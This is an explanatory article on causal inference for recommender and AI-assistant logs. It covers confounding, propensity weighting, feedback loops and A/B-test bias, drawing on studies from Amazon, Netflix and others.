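# Telling induced signals from organic ones when AI agents learn from other agents

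## What makes a signal induced, and why a log may not show it

Many AI systems learn from records of behaviour. A recommender, which is software that chooses items to show people, learns from clicks and ratings. Other systems learn from purchases, votes, medical outcomes or written reports. Anything a system learns from is called a *signal*, and the stored record of what a system did and what followed is a *log*. Signals are useful because they seem to be evidence of what people want or what works, but it is unsafe to read them that way when other software helped produce them.

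A shopper asks a shopping assistant for a running watch, the assistant suggests one, and the shopper buys it from an online store. The assistant is an *agent*, meaning software that chooses and takes actions, in this case using a language model to choose. The store's separate ranking system learns from purchases which watches to display most prominently, so the sale counts in that watch's favour. The sale is decent evidence of what shoppers like if the shopper would have bought the same watch without the assistant, but if the assistant caused the sale, the ranking system is partly learning which watches the assistant tends to suggest.

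A store often can't tell induced visits from organic ones by looking at its log. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with AI assistants to the same people's later browsing at twenty large retailers. In the day after an answer that recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store carried no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search, so they look like ordinary search traffic. Searches made just before the first visit named the product from the answer 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. Many shoppers apparently read the product's name in the chat and then searched for it.

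Employees of the vendor Scrunch AI wrote the study, which counts visits, not purchases. They withhold the size of their panel as commercially sensitive. They also estimate that the assistant raised visits to the named product within a day from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. This estimate assumes, as they state openly, that people would otherwise have kept to their earlier habits. The finding that most visits arrive unmarked does not depend on that assumption.

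### Induced by what, compared with what

An *intervention* is an action by a person or system that can change what a log later records. A signal is *induced* by an intervention if it would have been absent or different without that intervention, and *organic* with respect to the intervention if it would have been the same. Both definitions compare what happened with a counterfactual, which here is what would have happened without the intervention.

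The comparison is meaningful only for a specified intervention and outcome. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) requires anyone who designs a causal measure of a recommender to specify both. Changing either can change whether a signal counts as induced. If the shopper had wanted a watch for months and took the assistant's suggestion in place of a rival brand, the purchase is induced when the outcome is buying that particular watch, but organic when the outcome is buying any watch.

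"Organic" cannot mean "free of all influence", because every purchase has a history of prices, adverts, weather and advice from friends. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) presents a causal model of the advertising system behind Microsoft's search engine Bing. The model takes the user's intention as a starting point and does not explain it, but the paper notes that such starting points have causes outside the model. For instance, both users and advertisers worry about their budgets towards the end of the month. Similarly, a purchase can be organic with respect to an AI assistant and induced with respect to a friend's praise the week before. A learning system only has to determine whether the purchase would have happened without that assistant's recommendation.

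Even a click on a recommendation can be organic in this sense. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) describe a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. The shopper probably has winter clothing in mind and might well have searched for a hat anyway. For the products they studied, they estimate that at least 75% of such click-throughs would likely have occurred without the recommendations. A store that counts link clicks can therefore credit its recommender with visits that would have happened anyway, while missing visits that began in a chat window elsewhere.

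### Four ways to induce a signal

Software can induce a signal by quite different means, and the means matters for what a later test can detect.

- Selecting what people see: the assistant lists one watch out of fifty, and a shopper who would never have found it buys it.
- Swaying their choice: the assistant argues for that watch, and a shopper who had picked another one changes her mind.
- Fabricating a response: an agent posts a five-star review although no customer wrote or thought anything of the kind.
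- Repeating an existing response: an agent copies one customer's genuine review to three other sites, and the ranking system counts four satisfied customers.

Selecting and swaying both work through a real person, whose click or purchase is real. They often occur together, but an experiment can separate them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had about 2,000 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. With a search page that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% of readers chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chat assistant that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a statistically significant increase over the search page. When the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade readers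 to take the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

Persuasion affected readers' choices far more than selection did here, although the selection was mild, since the assistant put some books first but hid none. A system learning from these choices could not have separated the induced ones from the rest by asking readers or by watching what they did with the book. Only 22.3% of readers in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias. A "Sponsored" label together with an advance warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices to 55.5%, but that drop was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, readers in the persuasion group kept it about as often as everyone else.

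### Sixty purchases against twenty

In an invented example, an assistant shows an item to 100 people, and 60 buy it. Of 100 other people who don't see it, 20 buy it. A log of these purchases can only partly settle how many of the 60 the assistant induced.

The answer depends on how the assistant chose which 100 of the 200 people to show the item to. Suppose 80 of the 200 had already decided to buy it, the other 120 had no interest, and nothing on a screen would have changed anyone's mind. Based on their earlier searches, the assistant showed the item to 60 of the decided buyers and 40 of the uninterested people. Of the 100 people who saw the item, 60 bought it, compared with 20 of the 100 who didn't see it. This difference makes the assistant look effective, although it caused none of the purchases.

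Statisticians call this *confounding*. A common cause of an action and an outcome makes the action look more or less effective than it is. Here the common cause is the earlier decision to buy, which led to both the display and the purchase. Bottou and colleagues give the example of two treatments for kidney stones. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, a milder condition. The user's intention probably has a similar effect in Bing's advertising data, since searches by people who want to buy bring up ads with higher predicted click rates and also lead to more clicks.

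Company figures on shopping assistants can lead to the same mistake. Fortune (2025) reported Amazon's statement that customers who used its assistant, then named Rufus, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who did not, along with a forecast of over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales. A year later, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported a statement by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that US customers who use the assistant, by then renamed Alexa for Shopping, spend 50% more per order than those who do not. "Incremental" sales are sales that would not otherwise have happened, so the forecast is a causal claim. But people who open a shopping assistant may already be more ready to spend, and comparing users with non-users cannot by itself separate that from the assistant's effect.

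The computer scientist Judea Pearl built the distinction between observing and intervening into mathematical notation. P(buy | saw) is the share of buyers among the people who happened to see the item. P(buy | do(show)) is the share who would buy if someone stepped in and showed the item to everybody, whatever the assistant would have chosen. Formally, do(*X* = *x*) removes the rule that normally sets *X*, puts the fixed value *x* in its place and leaves the rest of the causal model alone. Whatever used to influence *X* then has no hold on it. For the 80 decided buyers and 120 uninterested people:

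- P(buy | saw) = 60/100 = 0.6, and P(buy | did not see) = 20/100 = 0.2;
- P(buy | do(show)) = P(buy | do(not show)) = 80/200 = 0.4.

The observed gap is 40 points, but the effect is zero. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same contrast for films. A recommender needs to predict how a person would rate a film if they were made to watch it, but the log contains ratings of films that people chose to watch, often because they already liked the director.

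Now change one thing, and let the assistant pick its 100 people by lot. A lottery has no connection with anyone's intentions, whether or not those intentions appear in the data. The two groups are therefore alike on average, and the 20 buyers among those who did not see the item indicate what the other group would have done without it. The expected effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. (With groups this small, luck alone could shift the gap by a dozen points either way. The reasoning from here on takes 60% and 20% as the true rates.)

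The useless assistant and the effective one leave the same log, with 60 purchases among 100 people in one group and 20 among 100 in the other. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data, under stated assumptions, determine it. The effect of the display is not identifiable from these counts, and data from a million more shoppers would not help, because both assistants would still produce the same proportions. The effect becomes identifiable if we also know that the assistant chose at random who saw the display.

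### Estimating a share and judging a single purchase

Even the lottery leaves one question open. Of the 60 purchases, which ones did the assistant induce?

About 20 of the 100 people who saw the item would have bought it anyway. If the recommendation put none of them off, they are among the 60 buyers, and the other 40 purchases, two thirds of the total, were induced. But a recommendation can also repel people. If it drove away all 20, then all 60 buyers were people who would not otherwise have bought, and every purchase was induced. The 20 purchases missing from the log would be induced signals too. The induced share of the recorded purchases is therefore somewhere between two thirds and all of them.

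Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove this in general form. Their *probability of necessity*, PN, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both did occur. Write *p*₁ for the rate of purchase among people who saw the item and *p*₀ for the rate among those who did not. If there is no confounding, then

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

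With 0.6 and 0.2, the lower bound is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the upper bound is 0.6/0.6, or 1. Tightening these bounds requires further assumptions or data. For example, assuming monotonicity, meaning that the display never turns a buyer into a non-buyer, fixes PN at exactly two thirds. With only a log from an assistant that chose in some unknown way, PN can be anything from 0 to 1.

The bound also applies to real experiments. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, the persuading and neutral assistants used the same interface but had different instructions. Readers chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the persuading assistant and 26.8% of the time with the neutral one. Taking these rates at face value, at least 1 − 26.8/61.2, or about 56%, of the sponsored choices in the persuasion group would have gone to an unsponsored book under the neutral assistant, but no one can tell which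 readers made those choices.

More detail about each buyer narrows the range. Suppose that 20 people in each group of the lottery had searched for the item beforehand, and that 18 of those 20 buy it in both groups. The other 80 make 42 purchases in the group that sees the display and 2 in the group that doesn't. By the formula, the chance that a purchase was induced is between 0 and 11% for a buyer who had searched, and at least 95% for one who had not. These probabilities may be good enough to decide how much weight a learning system should give each purchase, but they still describe types of buyer and can't establish whether a particular purchase was induced. Similarly, an estimate of how many posts were induced on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, doesn't identify which ones were.

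In *Causal Structure Learning with Recommendation System*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat the question of whether a recommender changed a given choice as unidentifiable from feedback data. They describe three things that can happen when a shopper already has an item in mind. The recommender may happen to offer that item, and the shopper takes it. It may offer something else and change the shopper's mind. Or the shopper may ignore the offer and search for the intended item. The first two cases both appear in the log as a recommendation followed by a click, so an individual shopper's log can't distinguish them.

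Estimating a share requires much less. In the Amazon study, Sharma and colleagues reached their 75% figure without classifying individual clicks. They found more than 4,000 products that had a sudden jump in visitors while direct traffic to a recommended item stayed flat. If interest in the hat has not changed, extra clicks on it must come from the extra people who visited the gloves page and saw the hat there. Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visitors gives the rate at which the recommendation itself causes a click. The method depends on demand for the recommended item having really been constant, and the result applies only to those products in 2013 and 2014.

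### Correcting a log with action probabilities

A system need not choose by pure lot for its log to be usable. It is enough that chance plays some part in each choice and that someone writes down how large a part. An *action probability*, also called a propensity, is the chance with which a system chose the action it took. *Inverse weighting* divides each recorded outcome by its action probability, so that a case the system was unlikely to produce stands in for the many similar cases it passed over. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the technique from medical and survey statistics to the evaluation of recommenders. For *N* people, the estimated rate of purchase if everyone saw the item is

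(1/*N*) × the sum, over people who saw it, of (1 if the person bought, otherwise 0) / (probability that the assistant would show it to that person).

The useless assistant in the earlier example used a weighted lottery to choose who saw the item. A decided buyer had a 3/4 chance of seeing it, and an uninterested person had a 1/3 chance. The assistant showed the item to 60 of the 80 decided buyers and 40 of the 120 uninterested people.

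| Group | Saw the item | People | Purchases | Action probability | Purchases ÷ action probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided buyers | yes | 60 | 60 | 3/4 | 80 |
| Uninterested | yes | 40 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Decided buyers | no | 20 | 20 | 1/4 | 80 |
| Uninterested | no | 80 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The weighted purchases come to 80 out of 200 with the display and 80 out of 200 without it. Both rates are 40%, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The analyst did not have to know who had already decided to buy, because the recorded probabilities contained all the information about the assistant's selection that was relevant to the estimate.

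Even when the method works as intended, a handful of rare cases can swing the result, because a purchase that followed an action with a probability of 1 in 100 counts 100 times. Schnabel and colleagues describe this as accepting a more variable estimate in exchange for an unbiased one.

The formula fails when the system never tried some of the actions. Suppose the assistant had shown the item only to the 80 decided buyers. The formula would give 80/200, or 40%, as the rate if everyone saw the item, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 100%, because the other 120 people never had the chance to respond. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward of the untried actions, and that a system trained this way can settle on a bad policy even with unlimited data. Their remedies are to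 rule out untried actions, to fill in guessed rewards for them, or to stay close to the policy that produced the log. The problem is common because, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes, real systems often choose deterministically, for instance by always taking the option with the highest score.

Missing probabilities are a second obstacle, and probably the usual one when a system learns from somebody else's agent. An analyst who assumed a probability of one half for all 200 people would get 60% and 20% again, and so the same illusory effect. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that inverse weighting is free of bias only if the probabilities are properly specified, and lists obtaining them in complex settings as an open problem. A company that runs its own recommender can record the probabilities at the moment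 of choice, but the store in the opening example cannot see how likely an outside assistant was to name one watch over another.

Analysts can try to estimate the probabilities from what the log contains, such as a shopper's age or past purchases. They have to do this when people choose for themselves what to watch or buy, because no system set a probability. But the log may omit a common cause, one that affects both what people choose and how they rate it. If people watch films by a favourite director and the log does not name directors, the estimated probabilities will be wrong, and the errors will be related to the ratings. Wang and colleagues propose a partial solution. They infer a stand-in for the hidden cause from the pattern of films each person watched. They acknowledge that no test can confirm that an analyst has measured every common cause.

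### Provenance as another route

Statistical correction tries to reconstruct how a signal came about, and the alternative is to record this from the start. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. It usually travels as *metadata*, which is data attached to a message or log entry to describe it, such as its sender, cause or source. For example, the referral code in a web address shows which link a visitor followed to a store. In the study by Iannelli and Ai, the code identified the assistant in only 11% of visits after a recommendation, because it records the last click and nothing before it.

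Good provenance can settle individual cases of fabricated and repeated signals. A verified order shows that a reviewer bought the product, and a trail back to the original identifies the three copies. Statistical methods can work poorly here, because the reports alone may not show that they share a source. Provenance is less useful for selecting and swaying. A complete and accurate record could show that the assistant recommended the watch ten minutes before the sale, but the shopper might have bought it without the recommendation.

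Such a record can supply the missing inputs for a causal estimate by showing that a recommendation took place, what the alternatives were, and with what probability the assistant chose among them. Iannelli and Ai describe an experiment that would produce this data by randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names and measuring the visits that follow. If the assistant's operator passed on those probabilities with each referral, the store could work out how many of its sales the recommendations had induced, but it would still know only the probability that any single sale was induced.

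## Ratings and clicks that a recommender helped to produce

Once a recommender has been running for a while, many of the clicks and ratings it learns from are responses to its own earlier recommendations. When a system's actions shape the data that later train it or another system, the cycle is called a *feedback loop*. Inverse weighting can correct for the loop if someone recorded the action probabilities. Often no one did, so an analyst has to find another way to separate people's own tastes from the recommender's influence.

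### Subtracting the recommender from a table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this with very little information. They start from a single table of ratings, with a row for each person and a column for each item, and no record of dates or of what the recommender displayed. They treat the table as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + recommended ratings.

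The true ratings are organic with respect to the recommender, meaning that they would have been the same without it.

Many different pairs of tables add up to the same observed one. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, recovering the true ratings is "impossible without strong modeling assumptions". They make five:

1. The recommender works by similarity. It predicts how a person would rate an item from that person's ratings of similar items, and it works out which items are similar from the table itself. When people accept its suggestions, their ratings enter the table and shape the next round. In symbols, *O* = *T* + *H* ⊙ (*O M*), where *O* is the observed table, *T* the true one and *M* the similarity of each pair of items. *H* has a 1 wherever a person followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
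2. A probability can stand in for *H*, which nobody could fill in without interviewing the users. In each round, people accept recommendations at some average rate.
3. The recommender leaves each person's average rating roughly unchanged, along with the overall size of each item's ratings (the square root of the sum of their squares). Both tables can then be centred and rescaled in the same way.
4. A single constant α, between 0 and 1, describes every round. Effects that have gone round the loop twice get a weight of α², those that have gone round three times get α³, and so on.
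5. These effects shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Formally, the largest eigenvalue of α*T*ᵀ*T* is below 1.

The last three assumptions keep the recommender's effects secondary to people's own tastes. With *O* and *T* now standing for the centred and rescaled tables, all the rounds add up to

*O* = *T*(*I* + α*T*ᵀ*T* + α²(*T*ᵀ*T*)² + …) = *T*(*I* − α*T*ᵀ*T*)⁻¹.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any table into separate patterns. One pattern might be that some people rate all westerns high and all musicals low, while others do the reverse. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. Under the five assumptions, the observed and true tables contain the same patterns at different strengths. If a pattern's true strength is *t*, its observed strength is *s* = *t*/(1 − α*t*²). Solving for *t* gives the correction:

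*t* = −1/(2α*s*) + √(1/(4α²*s*²) + 1/α).

With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 becomes about 0.78, a 61% reduction, and one of 0.5 becomes about 0.41, a 17% reduction. However strong the observed pattern is, its corrected strength stays below 1, because the fifth assumption rules out anything higher. Recombining the patterns at their corrected strengths gives the estimate of the true ratings.

### When a shared taste looks like a recommender's effect

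The correction cuts strong patterns most because a recommender of this kind would have amplified them. But fans of westerns would rate westerns alike even without a recommender. We would observe a strength of 2 if the true strength were 0.78 and a recommender had amplified it with α = 1, or if the true strength were 2 and there were no recommender (α = 0). The tables of ratings would be identical in both cases, so the true strength can't be identified from the ratings alone.

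The value of α therefore has to come from outside the table. Sinha and colleagues set it to 1 for every real dataset because that produces the sharpest contrast between observed and corrected ratings. Even if no recommender had influenced the ratings, the formula would still shrink the strongest tastes and count the difference as a recommender's effect.

They also use the method to compute an influence score. For each item, they plot corrected ratings against observed ones and fit a straight line. The score is the share of ratings far enough from the line to count as affected.

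| Ratings | Influence score |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two sets | 0.039 and 0.049 |
| MusicLab (songs), weak social influence | 0.107 |
| Fine Foods | 0.121 |
| MusicLab (songs), strong social influence | 0.151 |
| RateBeer | 0.153 |
| Wine Ratings | 0.160 |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.222 |
| Netflix | 0.266 |
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 0.283 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.303 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.382 |

MusicLab offers the best check because its data come from an experiment. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 people download unfamiliar songs with or without knowing earlier participants' choices. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The influence score is also higher in the version with stronger influence, as it should be. But the influence came from download counts, not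 from a recommender that compares items, so the score also picks up other kinds of herding. The version with weaker influence can't serve as a zero point either, because eight of its nine groups saw download counts.

Sinha and colleagues describe Jester as having no recommender, which was supposed to make it a baseline for the method. But R Documentation's *Jester Dataset* traces the ratings to the "Jester Online Joke Recommender System". That system first asked everyone to rate a common set of jokes, so recommendations may have had little effect on many of the ratings. Jester's low score could be right, but it doesn't confirm that the method gives a low score when there is no recommender.

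The beer and wine scores are more damaging. They were higher than the score for Fine Foods, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that features such as a wine's age or a beer's alcohol content sway most people's ratings in the same direction. If so, shared taste raised the scores without any influence from a recommender, which is the error the formula should be prone to. The same doubt applies to the film scores. Sinha and colleagues take Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommender matched people's tastes better than MovieLens's did, and they attribute the rise across the three MovieLens sets to influence building up over time. But the largest MovieLens set also covers twelve times as many films as the smallest.

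The method identified recommended items well in simulated data, where the researchers knew which ratings a recommender had caused. But the simulated recommender worked by item similarity, much as the model assumes.

A stricter test is to have people rate items picked at random, so that neither their taste nor a recommender determines which items get rated. Wang and colleagues point to two public datasets with such ratings. They warn that test sets made the usual way, by holding back part of the log, overweight popular items and active users. Sinha and colleagues did not run a randomised test.

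Later work has explicitly treated the earlier recommender as a source of confounding. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, examined Reasoner, a dataset in which people rated items and also stated whether they really liked them. People said they liked many of the items they had rated low. This is evidence that a rating is an imperfect record of taste, but it doesn't show that a recommender caused the mismatch. Their correction assumes that the hidden influences on a user are independent of that user, which seems hard to defend for a personalised recommender, because it selects items based on who the user is.

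### Surges in demand on Amazon

The table of ratings has no variation in exposure that is unrelated to taste. A *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control that exposes people to something almost at random, can supply that variation. Sharma and colleagues used sudden surges of interest in particular products to estimate that at least 75% of recommendation clicks on Amazon were organic.

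The logs record 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014, made by 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. Referral codes in Amazon's web addresses let the researchers separate clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations from direct visits, which came through search or ordinary browsing.

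The researchers looked for days when a product had at least five times its usual traffic, and also five times the traffic of the day before and of the average day in the previous week. This gave 4,774 surges across 4,126 products. The event that causes a surge can also raise interest in the recommended products. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, some viewers probably became curious about his older ones too. They therefore kept a surge only if direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30% of the size of the surge.

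In an invented example, a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits a week, and 12 of them lead to a click on a recommended hat. A television programme mentions the gloves, and the next week the page gets 300 visits and 18 clicks, while direct visits to the hat don't change. The 200 extra visits produce 6 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes a click in 3% of visits. At that rate, it accounts for 3 of the 12 clicks in an ordinary week. The other 9, or 75%, come from people who would have found the hat anyway.

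Sharma and colleagues call these *convenience clicks*, because the link only saved the shopper a search. If *v* is the number of visits to the gloves page and *v*′ the number by people who might have gone on to the hat without the link, then

clicks = ρ(*v* − *v*′) + σ*v*′,

where ρ is the rate at which the recommendation causes clicks and σ is the rate of convenience clicks. When interest in the hat is constant, so is *v*′. The change in clicks divided by the change in visits is then ρ. For the Amazon products, ρ came to about 3%. Applying it to all the visits before the surge, as though none of those visitors would have found the recommended product alone, gives the largest number of clicks that the recommender could have caused. That was about a quarter of the clicks recorded, which is why the estimate for the rest is "at least" 75%.

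But demand for the hat could rise while direct visits stay flat. If the television programme also made people want the hat, and they all used the link on the gloves page because it was there, the analyst would wrongly count their clicks as induced. This would overstate the recommender's effect, so the true organic share would be above 75%.

The organic share is at least 75% only if other errors are small. The method assumes that visitors on ordinary days click at the same rate as visitors during a surge. If a surge brings bargain hunters who ignore everything except the discounted product, the estimated rate will be too low. The researchers checked price histories for 30 products and saw no noticeable change on the day of the surge, and leaving out the holiday season made no significant difference. People with a strong interest in the product's category were somewhat more common during surges.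 But the method also requires direct visits to stay flat, which favours recommended products that few people want and so lowers the estimated rate.

Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that offers some outside support. A Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of 600,000 users and withheld them from others, and the recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. At Amazon, recommendation clicks made up about 30% of product page visits. If a quarter of those clicks were induced, the recommender caused roughly 8% of all visits, which is close to the experiment's result. The sites differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but counting every recommendation click as induced would have given about 30%, several times the experiment's figure.

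The same researchers, Sharma, Hofman and Watts, later replaced the search for surges with a more general rule in *Split-door criterion* (2016). They examined pairs of products over 15-day periods and kept those where visits to one product were statistically independent of direct visits to the other. More than 7,000 of about 114,000 cases passed. In these cases, recommendations caused a click in 2.6% of visits, compared with 9.6% from simple counting across all pairs. Depending on the product category, 50–80% of recommendation traffic would have occurred without the recommendations. Because the study used the same data as the earlier work, it tests the method of choosing cases and is not an independent replication.

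The newer method still assumes *connectedness*, which no data can confirm. Under this assumption, anything that makes people both visit the gloves page and click through to the hat must also send some people to the hat directly. This is plausible on a site where searching is easy. In simulations, a hidden cause that broke this assumption distorted the result badly only when it strongly affected both the visits and the clicks.

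Direct visits have also become harder to interpret since 2014. Many shoppers in Iannelli and Ai's study reached a store through a web search after an AI assistant had named the product. Such a visit is organic with respect to the store's own recommender but may be induced by the assistant. A surge in visits caused by an assistant could still serve as a natural experiment on the store's recommender, provided the assistant didn't also promote the product that the recommender suggested.

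### Separating taste from exposure at Netflix

A company that runs its own recommender can randomize some recommendations instead of waiting for a surge. Netflix does this to learn more about what people like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used this random variation to estimate people's tastes separately from the effect of recommendations. Nearly all of the researchers were Netflix employees.

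In their model, a title's appeal to a viewer on a given day is the viewer's taste for it, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it, plus chance. They infer taste from everything the viewer has watched, and the bonus depends on the title and its position on the homepage. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. To interpret the bonus as a causal effect, they assume that what Netflix displayed was as good as random after accounting for everything the recommender knew about the viewer, the title and the moment.

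Unlike Sinha and colleagues, the researchers could test their model against a large experiment. For five weeks, Netflix randomly changed how often certain categories of title appeared, in eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what viewers actually did. This supports the model's account of what happens when recommendations change, though it can't confirm every viewer's estimated taste.

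People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than the average user who gets no such recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide the gap into three parts:

- 51.3% is *selection*, because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title.
- 6.8% is *exposure*, the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user.
- 41.9% is *targeting*, the extra effect on the people Netflix picks, over and above its effect on an average user.

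Only the part of the gap due to selection is organic with respect to the recommendation, so nearly half of the gap is induced, compared with at most a quarter of the Amazon clicks. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different behaviour, and because Amazon showed the same links to everyone who visited a product page, while Netflix personalises its homepage.

The large figure for targeting depends partly on the form of the model. Every viewer gets the same bonus for a given title and position, but it raises the chance of watching more for someone who was already inclined to watch. For example, a bonus that triples the odds of watching raises a 1% chance to about 3%, and a 10% chance to 25%. Even so, the result casts doubt on the single acceptance rate in Sinha and colleagues' method, since a good recommender will aim its suggestions at the people most likely to accept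 them.

### Training on the results without correcting them

Many recommenders retrain on their users' behaviour. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the consequences in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Because they set each simulated user's tastes, they could measure how far behaviour drifted from those tastes.

Each simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. Each item has a fixed value, or *utility*, to each user, and the user knows about 98% of that value in advance. At each step, every user picks one item they haven't had before, based on the item's known value and its position in the recommender's list. Users choose the tenth item over the top one only if its known value is more than six times as high.

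The researchers compared four common types of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches item features to users, one uses the choices of a user's social contacts, and one uses *matrix factorisation*, which finds hidden patterns of taste in past choices. They added a random recommender and an ideal one with access to the true utilities. In one version, they trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, and observed the results for another 50. In the other, they waited 10 steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far. They repeated each simulation ten times with different random starting points.

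To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender ranked as most similar and computed the pair's *Jaccard index*, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. If two people have each picked ten items and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared each result with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

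After one round of training, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Overlap also rose between users paired at random, and it rose most when the recommender ranked items by popularity.

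Some of this follows from the design. Users who know 98% of an item's value have little to learn from a recommender, so it can mislead them more than it can help. They must also pick something at every step, even if the list is poor. But when Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to correct for the recommender's influence, in what they call a preliminary exploration, utility rose and overlap fell. This suggests that uncorrected training caused much of the harm.

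*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. With the improvements, viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the concentration of viewing, measured by summing the squares of each title's share of plays, fell by 1.2%. Plays moved from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half.

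So a recommender can improve and spread viewing more widely even though it learns from viewing it helped to produce. The experiment doesn't settle whether the feedback loop makes people more alike, because both groups used recommenders that had learned from such data. Concentration across items is also a different measure from overlap between users. In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, matrix factorisation and feature matching made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unequal across items. Using their Netflix model, Zielnicki and colleagues similarly estimate that switching to a basic form of matrix factorisation would raise the concentration of viewing by 37.5% and cut engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, by 4%. Random recommendations would lower concentration by only 2.5% and cut engagement by 16%.

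The loop can also mislead researchers who never run a recommender. Most of them test new algorithms on old logs, and Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour algorithms similar to the one running when the log was made. MovieLens, a widely used source of test data, recommends films by comparing people's past ratings, so methods that do the same will probably score well on its data. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to at the very least record which recommender was in use alongside what people did.

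## Two recommenders that train on each other's clicks

Companies usually compare a new recommender with the current one in an *A/B test*. They randomly assign each user to the new recommender (the treatment) or the current one (the control), then measure how much each group clicks, watches or buys. The random split prevents confounding, but both recommenders usually keep learning during the test, and companies commonly train both on everyone's clicks. Each recommender therefore learns partly from clicks on the other's recommendations.

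Brennan, Cong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. An A/B test relies on the assumption that one user's behaviour doesn't depend on which recommender another user got. Pooled training data breaks this assumption, because a click in the treatment group today can change what the control group sees tomorrow. The company wants to compare giving everyone the new recommender with giving everyone the current one, but it observes neither during the test.

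### Who pays for exploration

In an invented example, a video app tests two recommenders. The *explorer* uses a tenth of its recommendations to show videos that hardly anyone has seen, and users click on only 3% of those. The *greedy* recommender always shows whatever has the best record so far. If neither finds any good new videos, users click on 10% of the proven videos they see. If the explorer serves everyone, it finds enough good new videos to raise that rate to 16%. If it serves half of the users, it finds half as many, and the rate rises to 13%.

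| | Explorer | Greedy | Explorer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves everyone | 14.7% | 10% | +4.7 points |
| A/B test, pooled clicks | 12% | 13% | −1 point |
| A/B test, separate clicks | 12% | 10% | +2 points |

The explorer's 14.7% is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 16%, and its 12% is the same sum with 13% in place of 16%. In the pooled test, both groups of users see the explorer's discoveries, but only its own users see the failures. The company would therefore reject a recommender that would have raised its click rate by almost half. If each recommender trains only on its own users' clicks, the explorer correctly wins, but by less than half of its true lead, because it still has only half of the users to experiment on.

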